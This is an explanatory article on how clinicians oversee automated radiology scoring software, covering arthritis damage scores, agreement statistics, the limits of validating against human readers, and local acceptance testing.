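# Human oversight of automated image scoring in radiology: how clinicians check machine readings and the training this takes

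## What an image score is, how software produces one, and what oversight means

An image score is a number or grade that sums up some feature of a medical image, such as how far arthritis has damaged a hand. Readers assign scores under written rules, so that two readers of the same image should reach roughly the same answer. Doctors use scores to choose treatments and to follow a disease over years, and drug trials use them to measure whether a treatment works. Specialists used to produce nearly all of these scores by eye, but software now produces many of them. An automated scorer is a program that scores medical images to guide care, and its overseer is the person whose job is to monitor it and step in when it goes wrong.

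### The Sharp/van der Heijde score

Rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints and, without treatment, destroys them. The damage appears on a plain X-ray, or radiograph, as erosions, which are small areas of missing bone at the joint, and as joint space narrowing, where the gap between two bones has shrunk. The Sharp/van der Heijde score adds up both across the hands and feet.

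*Artificial intelligence and the future of radiographic scoring in rheumatoid arthritis* (Bird, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2022) traces the score's development back to the 1940s. The earliest method gave the whole hand a single grade, and the disease could advance a long way before the grade changed. In 1971 Sharp and colleagues proposed grading joints one by one. Van der Heijde's 1989 version added joints in the feet, where damage often starts early, and dropped some wrist joints that overlapping bones tend to hide. Drug companies used this version in 73% of the trials they ran between 1994 and 2020.

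The reader checks 16 places in each hand and wrist for erosions and 15 for narrowing, then six joints in each foot for both. *The utility of MRI in predicting radiographic erosions in the metatarsophalangeal joints*, a study of toe joints, defines the grades. A small distinct erosion scores 1 point, a larger one 2, and one that covers more than half the joint surface 3, up to a total of 5 for each bone surface. Narrowing scores 0 if there is none, 1 if it is in one spot, 2 if it is general but at least half the space is left, 3 if less than half is left, and 4 if the bones have fused or slipped completely out of line. A knuckle with one small erosion and half its space gone therefore adds 3 points. Erosions can add up to 160 points in the hands and 120 in the feet, where each joint can score up to 10. Narrowing can add another 168, so the maximum total is 448.

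Few patients come near that. Klarenbeek (2013), in *Targeted treatment in early rheumatoid arthritis*, reports on 498 patients in a Dutch treatment trial. Their median score at the start was 3, and their scores rose by an average of 3.4 points in the first year. In practice, the change that matters is often a few points on a very long scale. Scoring is also too slow for a busy clinic, though tolerable in a trial. Klarenbeek reports that a reader trained in the method needs 25 minutes to score seven sets of hand and foot films, or about three and a half minutes a set.

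Other scores follow the same idea. For bone age, a reader compares a child's hand radiograph with reference images and estimates how mature the skeleton is. A coronary calcium score adds up the calcified deposits that a CT scan shows in the heart's arteries, which helps estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lung severity scores grade how much of each lung zone an infection has clouded. For breast cancer, software rates how suspicious a mammogram looks from 1 to 10. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classifies 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.

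A rheumatologist who doubts a Sharp/van der Heijde total can go back to the film and grade the joints again. A radiologist can't rework the breast score by hand in this way, because no written rule leads from a mammogram to a 7 rather than an 8. The radiologist can only judge whether the score fits what the image shows, and later check whether the woman turned out to have cancer.

### How a network learns to score

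Most automated scorers are neural networks, which are programs that pass an image through many layers of arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Bird and colleagues explain that early layers pick out edges and textures, and later ones respond to more abstract patterns such as the severity of a disease. Developers train the network rather than writing grading rules into it. They feed it an image whose grade they already have, measure how far the output is from that grade, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeat this over many images.

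*Deep learning enables automatic detection of joint damage progression in rheumatoid arthritis* (Venäläinen, Biehl and colleagues, 2024) describes AuRA, a scorer the team built in Turku, Finland. AuRA follows a typical sequence, starting with four radiographs, one of each hand and foot. A first network finds the joints, and a second program works out which joint is which. Further networks grade each joint for erosion and narrowing, and AuRA adds up the grades.

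AuRA failed to find about 7% of the joint regions in testing. When it misses one, it fills in a median grade from joints that lie in similar places or tend to show similar damage. A clinician who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from joints the software missed. The raw totals also came out too low, so the developers multiply them by a fixed factor.

Venäläinen and colleagues developed AuRA on expert scores from 367 patients in two American studies, then tested it on 205 patients at their own hospital whose films a musculoskeletal radiologist had scored. AuRA's totals differed from the radiologist's by only 1.9 points on average, but the differences for individual patients were much larger, and 95% of them should fall between about 44 points in one direction and 48 in the other. For 54 patients, there was a second set of films, taken an average of 4.6 years later. Their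 totals had risen by 5.3 points, and the changes AuRA computed correlated with the radiologist's at 0.74. AuRA therefore sorts patients by overall damage rather well but is less dependable for judging whether a particular patient has got worse.

Other programs do not locate the joints first. The one Bo, Coates and Papież built predicts the score directly from the hand radiograph. This removes one source of error, but it leaves clinicians without joint-by-joint grades to compare with the radiograph.

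The grades used to train scoring software usually come from experts, and good grades take a lot of work to produce. In *RAM-H1200*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,200 hand radiographs from six centers in Sapporo, Japan. At least two annotators, from a group of three radiological technologists and an orthopedic doctor, graded each image independently. They settled their differences by discussion, and a radiologist with 26 years of experience then checked the result.

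Developers can also train a network on outcomes instead of human scores. Bird and colleagues argue that copying human scores may be unnecessary, since a network could learn to predict pain or loss of function directly and might find signs that the scoring rules leave out. They also caution that a patient may be in pain from fibromyalgia, which does not show on the film, or have a stiff hand from osteoarthritis, and the network would then learn something other than rheumatoid damage. The choice between scores and outcomes also matters in testing, because any claim that a score is right depends on the reference standard it is compared with, such as expert consensus, a biopsy, or what later happens to the patient.

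### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Klarenbeek's thesis compares a simplified version of the Sharp/van der Heijde score, which records only whether each joint has damage, with the full score as the reference standard. In the first year of the trial, 185 of 439 patients got worse by at least one point on the full score. The simplified version flagged 169 patients as worse, 165 of them correctly.

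- Sensitivity is the share of affected patients that a test flags: 165 of 185, or 89%.
- Specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it leaves unflagged: 250 of 254, or 98%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are affected: 165 of 169, or 98%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. MASAI, a randomized trial in the Swedish breast screening program, compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim results for the AI-supported group, in which 2.2% of women were recalled for more tests, 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women screened, and 1.5% of women had false alarms. That false-alarm rate implies a specificity of around 98%, about the same as the arthritis shortcut, but only about 28% of the recalled women had cancer. Four in ten of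 the arthritis patients had got worse, whereas screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. With so few cancers to find, even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than cancers.

A score from 1 to 10 flags nobody until someone picks a threshold, the score at or above which something happens, such as a recall. *Missed and true interval cancers* looked back at the software's scores on screening mammograms for 46 cancers found between screening rounds. A threshold of 10 would have flagged 17 of these cancers, and a threshold of 8 would have flagged 27 but caused more false alarms among healthy women.

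The software's measured sensitivity also depends on which cancers the reference standard includes, so anyone who quotes a figure needs to specify them. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newest version of one product gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of those found between screening rounds.

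When the reference standard is another person's score, it matters how well two readers agree. For scores on a long scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than disagreement between readers, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Bird and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.90 between readers for the Sharp/van der Heijde score. Yang and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.57 for erosions and 0.45 for narrowing before they discussed their differences. Part of that gap may be due to differences between the patient samples, since the ICC falls when all the patients have similar, mild damage. Human scores still contain error, and software trained on them reproduces some of it.

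For yes-or-no judgments and short scales, the usual measure is kappa, which discounts the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers would agree on half the films by chance but agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Two readers in *Erosion-free rheumatoid arthritis* reached a kappa of 0.8 when they judged whether a patient had any erosions. A weighted kappa counts a three-grade disagreement more heavily than a one-grade disagreement.

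The correction for chance matters because most joints in most patients are healthy. One network in Yang and colleagues' tests matched the experts' erosion grade in 73% of joints but flagged only 16% of the joints that had erosions. The best weighted kappa of any network was 0.45 for erosions and 0.60 for narrowing, which Yang and colleagues judge not yet good enough for clinical use. In *AI automated radiographic scoring in rheumatoid arthritis*, Bird, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues likewise found too little evidence to justify using such scorers on patients. Automated scoring is much further along in breast screening, where it has been tested in randomized trials, so most of the evidence on how clinicians and automated scorers work together comes from that field.

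### How much the score counts

A hospital with an automated scorer has to decide how to use its scores. The most cautious option is to show the score to the clinician reading the image, who then decides. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79% when they had software support, with almost no change in reading time.

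The software's output can also count as a reading. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains that most European countries have two radiologists read every screening mammogram because two readers find more cancers than one. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations in which the software replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first. When they disagreed, another radiologist read the examination. This removed up to 87% of second readings.

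*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarizes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the software was a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its output. Any examination that scored above a preset threshold went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. In MASAI, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (one for scores of 1 to 9, two for a 10), and the radiologists saw the software's output as they read.

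The last option is to let the score be final, so that the software reports clearly normal examinations and no clinician reads them.

When a radiologist reads an image first and the software scores it separately, a disagreement is a sign that one of the readings is wrong. If the radiologist sees the score before forming an opinion, agreement is weaker evidence that the score is right, because the score may have influenced the radiologist's judgment.

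### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, the hospital has to assign the role, train the person and fit the work into its organization, so a radiologist who happens to notice odd scores is not yet an overseer. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer or less severe.

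The framework was developed at a 2025 research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues tested it on paper in four fields, from hiring to insulin pumps. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The exercise could not measure whether the framework reduces harm, so the framework is best read as a description of who should do what.

Gaube and colleagues give the radiology example of a program that examines head CT scans for bleeding. It marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of hemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's list. They describe at least three layers of oversight around the program.

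In **real-time oversight**, the radiologist who reports the scans checks them one at a time, comparing the software's marks and probability with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. It helps to know that the program is weak at handling movement during the scan, changes after surgery, and harmless calcium deposits that can be mistaken for something else. The radiologist can ignore the output, override it (replace the machine's score with their own), ask for a second opinion or call the neurosurgeons.

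**Systemic oversight** is the review of many scans together. Senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports every week or month, and again after a software update. They look for patterns that no single case reveals, including drift, which is a change in performance over time caused by changes in equipment, patients or software. If a program starts to miss slightly more bleeds on one scanner, each radiologist may see only a case or two and not suspect a problem. The reviewers can have the program recalibrated or retrained, restrict it to certain patients, or suspend it.

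**Compliance oversight** is the job of regulators, accreditation bodies and the hospital's compliance officers. They check audits and reports of harm against the product's approved use and the hospital's contracts, and they can order retraining or withdraw certification.

The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist in the example both uses the program and oversees it in real time. Whoever holds a role needs enough information to notice a problem and enough authority to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that under poor designs, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The layers depend on each other. When a radiologist overrides a false alarm for one patient, the safety team learns of it only if the system records the override. Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logging among the failures of systemic oversight.

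## How to judge a scorer that reads better than its overseers

A log of overrides shows when clinicians rejected the software's score, but not who was right. To find that out, someone has to look at the images again. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models* (Sun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams wrote programs to reproduce experts' Sharp/van der Heijde scores. Afterward, a musculoskeletal radiologist regraded the joints where the programs' grades were furthest from the experts': 201 of 7,896 grades for narrowing and 462 of 8,272 for erosions. The radiologist changed the expert grade in 97 of the narrowing cases and 192 of the erosion cases, or 44% of the grades reviewed.

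Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts were accurate, since the corrections came to only about 2% of all grades. But the radiologist looked only at disagreements, so a joint that the experts and the programs had misjudged in the same way kept its wrong grade.

All 289 of those grades counted against the programs until the radiologist corrected them. This hardly matters with a weak program, because most disagreements come from the program's errors. As programs improve, expert mistakes cause a larger share of the disagreements, and they cause most of them once a program is clearly better than the experts. Agreement with experts then stops measuring quality, and a program that reproduced an expert's mistakes would get a better mark than one that avoided them.

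### The ceiling on agreement with a reader

A reader's score is the patient's true score plus some error. Suppose that in a group of patients the true scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 90 and each reader's errors have a variance of 10. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so each reader's scores have a variance of 100. Two readers' scores have only the true score in common, so they correlate at 90/100, or 0.90, the same as the agreement between readers that Bird and colleagues cite for the Sharp/van der Heijde score.

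Now replace one reader with a perfect scorer, whose output is always the true score. Its correlation with the remaining reader is

90 / √(90 × 100) = √0.90 ≈ 0.95

A second human reader would reach a correlation of 0.90 and a flawless machine 0.95, so a machine that reads better than a human can gain at most 0.05. A difference that small is hard to measure. In a test on 100 patients, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with true values from about 0.85 to 0.93.

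The ceiling also moves with the patients. AuRA, the Finnish scorer, reached an agreement coefficient of 0.96 with the one radiologist who scored the films in Turku, as Venäläinen and colleagues report. This is above the ceiling, but AuRA isn't better than perfect. The Turku patients' scores ran from 0 to 342, and among patients who differ that much, a reader's errors are small by comparison, so the ceiling is higher. AuRA's typical error was still 23.6 points. (This is the root mean square error: square each error, take the average, then the square root.)

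### How many points of error a human score contains

A correlation measures how well readers rank patients. To decide whether one patient has got worse, a rheumatologist needs to know the error in points, and the usual measure is the smallest detectable change.

Suppose two readers each score how much a patient's damage has changed between two films, and call the standard deviation of the difference between their answers D. If the readers are equally good, each contributes half the variance, so one reader's error has a standard deviation of D/√2. Averaging the answers of k readers divides it by √k. Since 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations,

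smallest detectable change = 1.96 × D / (√2 × √k)

With D at 6 points and two readers, the result is 5.9 points. Any smaller change could be reading error alone.

The measure does not show whether a change matters to the patient. A group that included Verhoeven used measurement error because rheumatologists had no agreed definition of the smallest important progression. They derived an earlier version of the measure, the smallest detectable difference, from two observers' scores of films from 52 trial patients.

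Published values for the smallest detectable change vary a good deal. *Early increase in serum-COMP is associated with joint damage progression*, a five-year study of a blood marker, reports 5.8 points, even though its two readers had an ICC above 0.9. *Bone erosions in rheumatoid arthritis can be repaired* reports 12.8 points, on a version of the scale that leaves out the feet and stops at 280. *Heterogeneous Disease Trajectories Explain Variable Radiographic, Function and Quality of Life Outcomes*, a Canadian study of early arthritis, reports only 3.5 points a year, although its single reader had an ICC of just 0.74 with their own earlier scores. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but a lower ICC with a smaller error in points is what one would expect if the Canadian patients had mild and rather similar damage.

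These errors are large compared with the changes that doctors now want to detect. Bird and colleagues cite a review of drug trials published since 2010, in which the control groups worsened by an average of 0.1 to 2.2 points in a year. In the few trials that reported the smallest detectable difference, it was larger than the average change. A more precise scorer would be most useful for patients whose scores change this little, but it is also hardest to show with human scores that it is more precise for them.

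Readers reduce the error by scoring a patient's films side by side. Landewé and van der Heijde, in *Radiographic progression in rheumatoid arthritis*, explain that damage on successive films of one patient is highly correlated, often above 0.9, and that scoring the films together helps separate real progression from noise. A reader who mistakes a doubtful notch for an erosion on the first film will probably do the same on the second, and the error cancels out. For films scored this way, *Deciding on progression of joint damage in paired films of individual patients* (2005) recommends the smallest detectable change, because the older smallest detectable difference overstates the error.

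AuRA scores each visit separately and subtracts one score from the other, so it gets less of this benefit. In Turku, the changes it computed were on average 9.2 points larger than the radiologist's, which is more than the average change.

### Other things to compare a score with

The simplest remedy is to use more readers. In the example above, averaging two readers cuts the error variance from 10 to 5 and raises the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.97, and averaging four raises it to 0.99. Some studies resolve disagreements between readers instead. In *Tocilizumab may slow radiographic progression*, an analysis of two trials in children with arthritis, films on which the readers disagreed went to adjudication and a fresh reading. Others use a panel, as Weber, Terslev and colleagues (2026) did in *Performance of an artificial intelligence model compared with multiple human experts*, which compared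 a program that scores joint ultrasound with five rheumatologists who all teach the technique.

Panels confirm much of what pairs of readers see. *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs* looked at 22 joints whose scores had improved according to two readers. At least five of seven experts saw repair in each joint, though all seven agreed on only 15.

But averaging removes only the errors that differ from reader to reader. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged software programs' estimates of total damage. Adding one of the lower-ranked programs improved the result substantially, apparently because it erred in different places from the leading programs. If all the readers on a panel learned the same habit, adding more readers who share it won't remove the error. The Sharp/van der Heijde rules also exclude soft-tissue swelling and several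 wrist joints, so no panel that follows them could confirm that a program was right to use those signs.

Comparison with a consensus can also make a program look better than it is. *Automated detection of spinal bone marrow oedema in axial spondyloarthritis* tested software for detecting inflammation on spinal MRI scans. In one group of patients, the software's kappa with the readers' consensus was 0.50 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.47, which the study treats as comparable performance. But an expert would probably also agree better with a consensus than with one colleague, because a consensus contains less error. A fair comparison would measure the program and a single expert against the same consensus, formed without that expert.

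Testing repeatability requires no reference standard. Most scoring software gives the same answer each time it processes the same file, so a useful test needs two images of the same patient taken close together. In *Automated ultrasound system ARTHUR V.2.0 with AI analysis DIANA V.2.0*, a robot scanned the hands of 30 patients twice in a row and a program scored both scans. Such a test can reveal software that reacts to small differences in how the hand lies, but it can't reveal a consistent mistake. A program that gave every patient the same score would pass perfectly. Repeat tests also miss consistent mistakes by human readers, who repeat their own habits. Bird and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.96 to 0.99 when one reader scores the same films twice, against 0.90 between two readers.

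In breast cancer screening, a biopsy shows whether there is cancer without relying on anyone's reading of the mammogram, and follow-up does the same for women who had no biopsy. But doctors biopsy only what looked suspicious to someone, so a tumor that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as healthy tissue until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, which can take years.

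Biopsy is much less useful for joint damage. A sample of the joint lining shows inflammation rather than missing bone, and specialists have to read those slides too. *Interobserver variability in synovial tissue biopsy markers in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026) aimed to measure how far expert centers agree on slides from 38 patients. Later films help mainly to confirm erosions. A doubtful notch that has grown into a crater was almost certainly an erosion, but one that stays the same or fills in proves little, because treatment can halt erosions and sometimes repair them.

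Overseers can also compare a score with what it should predict, such as how well the patient functions. The Medical Independent (2025) reports work that Francesca Motta of Humanitas University in Milan presented on systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that can scar the lungs. Software and two chest radiologists assessed the scarring on CT scans, and the software's results tracked the patients' breathing tests more closely than the radiologists' did. This is better evidence than agreement with the radiologists would have been, because a radiologist's mistakes don't affect a breathing test.

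In arthritis the link with function is weaker. Joint damage scores correlate with the Health Assessment Questionnaire, in which patients rate their own disability, but pain, mood and other illnesses also affect the answers. If true damage correlates with disability at 0.40, the scores of a reader whose reliability is 0.90 would correlate with it at 0.40 × √0.90 ≈ 0.38, and those of a perfect scorer at 0.40. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take more than a thousand patients.

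Randomized trials offer another way to compare scorers without knowing any patient's true score. If a drug is known to protect joints, the better scorer should separate treated patients from untreated ones more clearly. Suppose patients' true changes have a variance of 16 within each group. Human reading error with a variance of 9 brings the total to 25, while machine error with a variance of 2.25 brings it to 18.25. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to this total, so a trial that used the machine would need 27% fewer.

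This test works only for groups, and it gets harder as treatment improves, because patients in the control group now worsen so little. A scorer can also do well on it by measuring the wrong thing. A drug that calms inflammation reduces swelling around a joint, and that swelling can show on a radiograph. A network that had learned to use swelling might therefore separate the two groups very well without measuring bone damage.

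### A calculation with three readers

Overseers can estimate a machine's error without knowing any patient's true score if two people and the machine have scored the same films and their errors are unrelated. Subtracting one set of scores from another cancels the true scores, and the variance of the differences is the sum of the two error variances.

Suppose the variance of the differences is 18 between readers A and B, and 11.25 between each reader and the machine:

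- error of A + error of B = 18
- error of A + error of machine = 11.25
- error of B + error of machine = 11.25

Adding the last two lines and subtracting the first leaves twice the machine's error, so

error variance of the machine = (11.25 + 11.25 − 18) / 2 = 2.25

Each reader's error variance is then 11.25 − 2.25 = 9. The machine's typical error is 1.5 points and each reader's is 3. The disagreements between their scores are therefore enough to show that the machine is twice as precise as the readers.

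The method can't detect constant errors. A machine that scored every patient ten points too low would get the same result as one without that error, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance. An average over all patients can also hide poor scoring of severe disease if the machine scores mild disease well. With few patients, the estimate is unstable and can even be negative.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Suppose A and B learned to score from the same teacher and both tend to count the bony wear of old age as rheumatoid damage. This shared error adds a variance of 6 to the 9 that each reader has separately, so each reader's true error variance is 15. If developers trained the machine on A's and B's scores, it probably makes the same error, and its true error variance is 2.25 + 6 = 8.25. But the shared error is the same in all three sets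 of scores, so it cancels out of every difference between them, and the calculation still gives 9 for each reader and 2.25 for the machine.

Now take a second machine that never learned the habit, with a true error variance of 2.25. Its scores differ from the readers' wherever the habit misleads them, so the variance of the differences rises from 11.25 to 17.25, and the calculation gives

(17.25 + 17.25 − 18) / 2 = 8.25

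The two estimates are swapped. The machine that copied the readers' mistakes has an estimate of 2.25 and a true value of 8.25, and the reverse is true of the machine that avoided them.

The assumption is safer when the readers come from another hospital and their scores played no part in the training, but it can still fail, because rheumatologists everywhere learn the same scoring rules from much the same reference films. A joint that is hard to see may well also mislead people and programs in the same direction. Sun and colleagues found that both had more trouble with erosions than with narrowing. A good result from the calculation therefore needs support from evidence other than image readings, such as patients' physical function or the treatment groups in a trial.

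### Do automated arthritis scorers beat experts?

Automated scorers are much faster than trained readers, but no test described here has yet shown one measuring rheumatoid joint damage more accurately, and in the most careful comparison the software was clearly worse.

Bird and colleagues' 2022 review found eight early studies, published from 2017 to 2020. The first, by Morita and colleagues, used 45 hand radiographs and gave the right erosion grade 51% of the time. In 2019 Hirano and colleagues trained a network on 186 radiographs and tested it on 30. It caught 88% of narrowed joints according to one rheumatologist's scores, but only 42% of eroded ones. The largest study, by Deimel and colleagues, used more than 5,000 radiographs from 640 patients and scored only narrowing, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 91% at the knuckles. None of the eight covered every joint in the Sharp/van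 der Heijde score, and all tested their software on the same group of patients that supplied the training radiographs.

Sun and colleagues ran the RA2-DREAM Challenge, a competition that finished in June 2020 and used 674 sets of hand and foot films from 562 patients. Teams trained their programs on 367 sets, and the organizers kept back 188 for the final test, which 13 teams entered. The winner's typical error on the total score was 0.44 on a logarithmic scale. Sun and colleagues describe this as very close to the experts' scores, but the gap looks larger in points. If the logarithms are natural, 0.44 means missing by a factor of about 1.55, so a patient whom the experts scored at 20 would typically get a score from 13 to 32.

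The organizers then ran the programs on 50 sets of poorer films from another trial. They report concordance indices of 0.71 to 0.82 and conclude that the methods carry over reasonably well to new images. The better programs mostly stayed ahead, but the index compares only the programs' rankings in the two tests and does not measure how accurate any of them were. Two readers had scored the films separately, so the organizers had the scores needed for the three-reader calculation, but they compared the programs with the readers' average instead.

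Venäläinen and colleagues' test in Turku shows more clearly how these programs perform elsewhere. Two of the competition's top programs had typical errors of about 35 points there and scored patients 22 to 24 points too low on average. The Turku patients had a median score of 41, against 13 in the training data, which contained too few badly damaged joints for the programs to learn to grade them properly. AuRA had a smaller error of 23.6 points, largely because its developers had corrected for this. But it made large errors in patients with little damage, and Venäläinen and colleagues say it is still at a very preliminary stage for clinical use.

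Bird and colleagues published the strictest test in 2025. They trained a network on 1,470 radiographs from 157 patients, then tested it on 589 radiographs from 253 patients at two other hospitals. Two people scored the films, and their consensus was the reference standard. The network agreed with the consensus less well than the two people agreed with each other. A program better than both people should have done the opposite, because both its scores and the consensus would contain less error than either person's scores. Human error in the reference standard therefore can't explain the result. The ICCs, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, were also far too low for human error to explain. Rank correlations were higher, from 0.16 to 0.55, so the network could rank patients roughly but couldn't place them on the scale. Bird and colleagues conclude that current systems aren't good enough for research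 either.

AuRA's agreement figure of 0.96 is surprisingly far from Bird and colleagues' 0.27, given that the two programs do the same job. The wide range of damage in Turku probably accounts for some of the gap, and AuRA was also trained on more than twice as many patients. The difference is a reason to report the spread of scores alongside any agreement figure.

Newer results are more encouraging but don't change the answer. Moradmand and Ren (2025), in *Automated Radiographic Total Sharp Score (ARTSS) in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, tested their program on 291 new patients, using the average of two radiologists' scores as the reference standard. They report a low error, but this shows only how close the program comes to that average. Judging whether it beats either radiologist would also require that radiologist's own error on the same films. The 2026 tests on the Sapporo radiographs point to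 the same weakness with erosions as the earlier work.

The RADAR program from Brest, France, has the best headline figures. *Modern Imaging with AI* (2026), a release from EULAR, the European rheumatology alliance, gives an accuracy of 95%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 99%. Pensec, Saraux and colleagues (*RADAR*, 2025) developed the program on films from 140 patients. Four trained readers scored the films, with a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 on a sample of 30. The developers then moved on to ESPOIR, a French collection of X-rays that spans 20 years of disease.

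Those figures cover only good-quality radiographs, and they apply to a yes-or-no judgment rather than a score that could be used to track a patient over time. They are also consistent with each other only if at least half of what the program judged was damaged, but most joints in most patients are healthy. Either the selected films showed unusually heavy damage or the release combines figures from different analyses.

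The same release describes ADMIRA, which scores inflammation on MRI scans and agreed well with visual scores in 180 patients with early arthritis. Its developers inspected the ten patients with the largest discrepancies and found that most arose because ADMIRA had overestimated inflammation in the bone. In the RA2-DREAM films, by contrast, the radiologist had corrected the human grade in almost half of the disagreements. There is no general rule for whether to believe the human or the machine score, so someone has to reread the disputed cases for each new system.

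### Training on outcomes instead of scores

If human scores limit what software can learn, developers could train it on function and pain instead, as Bird and colleagues proposed in 2022. The Sharp/van der Heijde rules leave out signs that people can't grade consistently, such as soft-tissue swelling and thinning of the bone near a joint, which often appear before any erosion. A network trained on outcomes could use these signs, along with extra views and joints, and might detect mild disease that the score misses.

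There is a precedent in knee osteoarthritis, which radiologists normally grade from X-rays on a five-step scale that helps to predict whether the patient will need a new joint. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reports on a model that predicted knee replacement directly from the radiograph in a study of 728 people. But the decision to replace a knee depends on how much pain the patient will put up with and whether surgery is available, as well as on the state of the knee.

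Bird and colleagues name two confounders, osteoarthritis and fibromyalgia, which would affect the score differently. Osteoarthritis is visible on X-rays, so a network that learned to predict poor function would raise the score for a disease that rheumatoid arthritis drugs don't treat. Bird and colleagues hope that automated scores could help persuade reluctant patients to accept stronger treatment, but a score inflated by osteoarthritis could persuade a patient to accept stronger drugs they don't need.

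Fibromyalgia doesn't show on films, so it mainly adds noise to the training data. Patients with clean films and severe pain weaken the connection between damage and outcome that the network is supposed to learn. Fibromyalgia could still bias the score if the network learned to use a visible feature that people with the condition tend to share.

Outcome training would also remove the clinician's most direct check, because a prediction of disability comes without joint grades to compare with the film. If the film looks clean and the score is high, the network may have detected early disease that no human reader would see, or it may be counting worn joints. The rheumatologist can't tell which by looking harder at the film, and their own Sharp/van der Heijde score no longer settles the question, because the software was meant to detect what that score misses.

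The evidence would have to come from groups of patients instead. A hospital could run the software on the hands of people who have osteoarthritis but not rheumatoid arthritis. High scores there would show that the software counts osteoarthritis as rheumatoid damage. The hospital could also check whether the score still predicts function among patients who have neither osteoarthritis nor fibromyalgia. The three-reader calculation would be a poor guide, because it marks a machine as wrong when it avoids a mistake the readers share. A questionnaire that supplied the training data is a poor test too, for the same reason that experts' scores are a poor test of software trained on them. A network trained on function would need a different test, such as telling treated patients from untreated ones in a trial.

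Developers could also have the software report ordinary joint grades next to its prediction. The rheumatologist could then look more closely at patients whose grades and prediction diverge, though the grades wouldn't explain the prediction.

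## Testing the system on local images and setting its threshold

A scoring system can work well in the hospitals that supplied its training images and poorly in others. A hospital therefore needs to test the system on its own images before the scores affect any patient, a step called acceptance testing. Imaging departments already do this with new scanners, and a medical physicist usually runs the tests. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that software likewise needs a thorough test before first use, regular checks afterward, and training for the people who will work with it.

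They cite several cases in which an outside or local test exposed a problem. Independent auditors found that a program from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse locally than reported. In the Argentine province of Salta, a program meant to identify teenagers at high risk of pregnancy had looked accurate because its developers tested it on nearly the same data they had trained it on. In radiology, Voter and colleagues ran a commercial program for detecting brain hemorrhage on scans from their own site. It was less accurate there, and they could not identify the cause of some of its errors.

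The most detailed public instructions for local testing are for tuberculosis, an infection that usually affects the lungs. Software scores each chest X-ray, and people whose X-rays score above a threshold give a sample of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) for a laboratory test. Because the laboratory test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, researchers can use it to measure the software's errors fairly directly. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a procedure for choosing the threshold.

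### Checking the label, the version and the match

The radiologist who will be responsible for the system should start by reading the manufacturer's statement of intended use, preferably before the hospital buys it. The statement should specify the patients, the images and the task. The limits can be narrow. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that its recommendation on tuberculosis software applies to people aged 15 and over and to digital X-rays taken from the front or back. The recommendation doesn't apply to side views, and nobody knows how far it holds for X-rays on film.

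Mahmood and colleagues cite adult software used on children as an example of use outside such limits. Clinics can also easily let a program replace a reader when the manufacturer intended it only as an aid. WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), a draft specification for manufacturers, covers only programs meant to replace the reader.

The version number matters as much as the product name. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that makers of laboratory tests usually rename a test when they improve it, whereas software companies change the program but keep the brand name. A study from a salesperson may therefore describe a program the hospital can no longer buy. WHO's draft asks manufacturers for a table showing every version in their evidence, what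 changed between versions, and why results from an older one still hold, and a hospital can ask for the same table.

Next, the physicist and the radiologist compare the hospital's scanners, imaging protocols, views and patients with those in the manufacturer's validation data. Often the manufacturer hasn't disclosed enough to allow the comparison. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose the age, sex, race and body mass index of the patients and the type of equipment.

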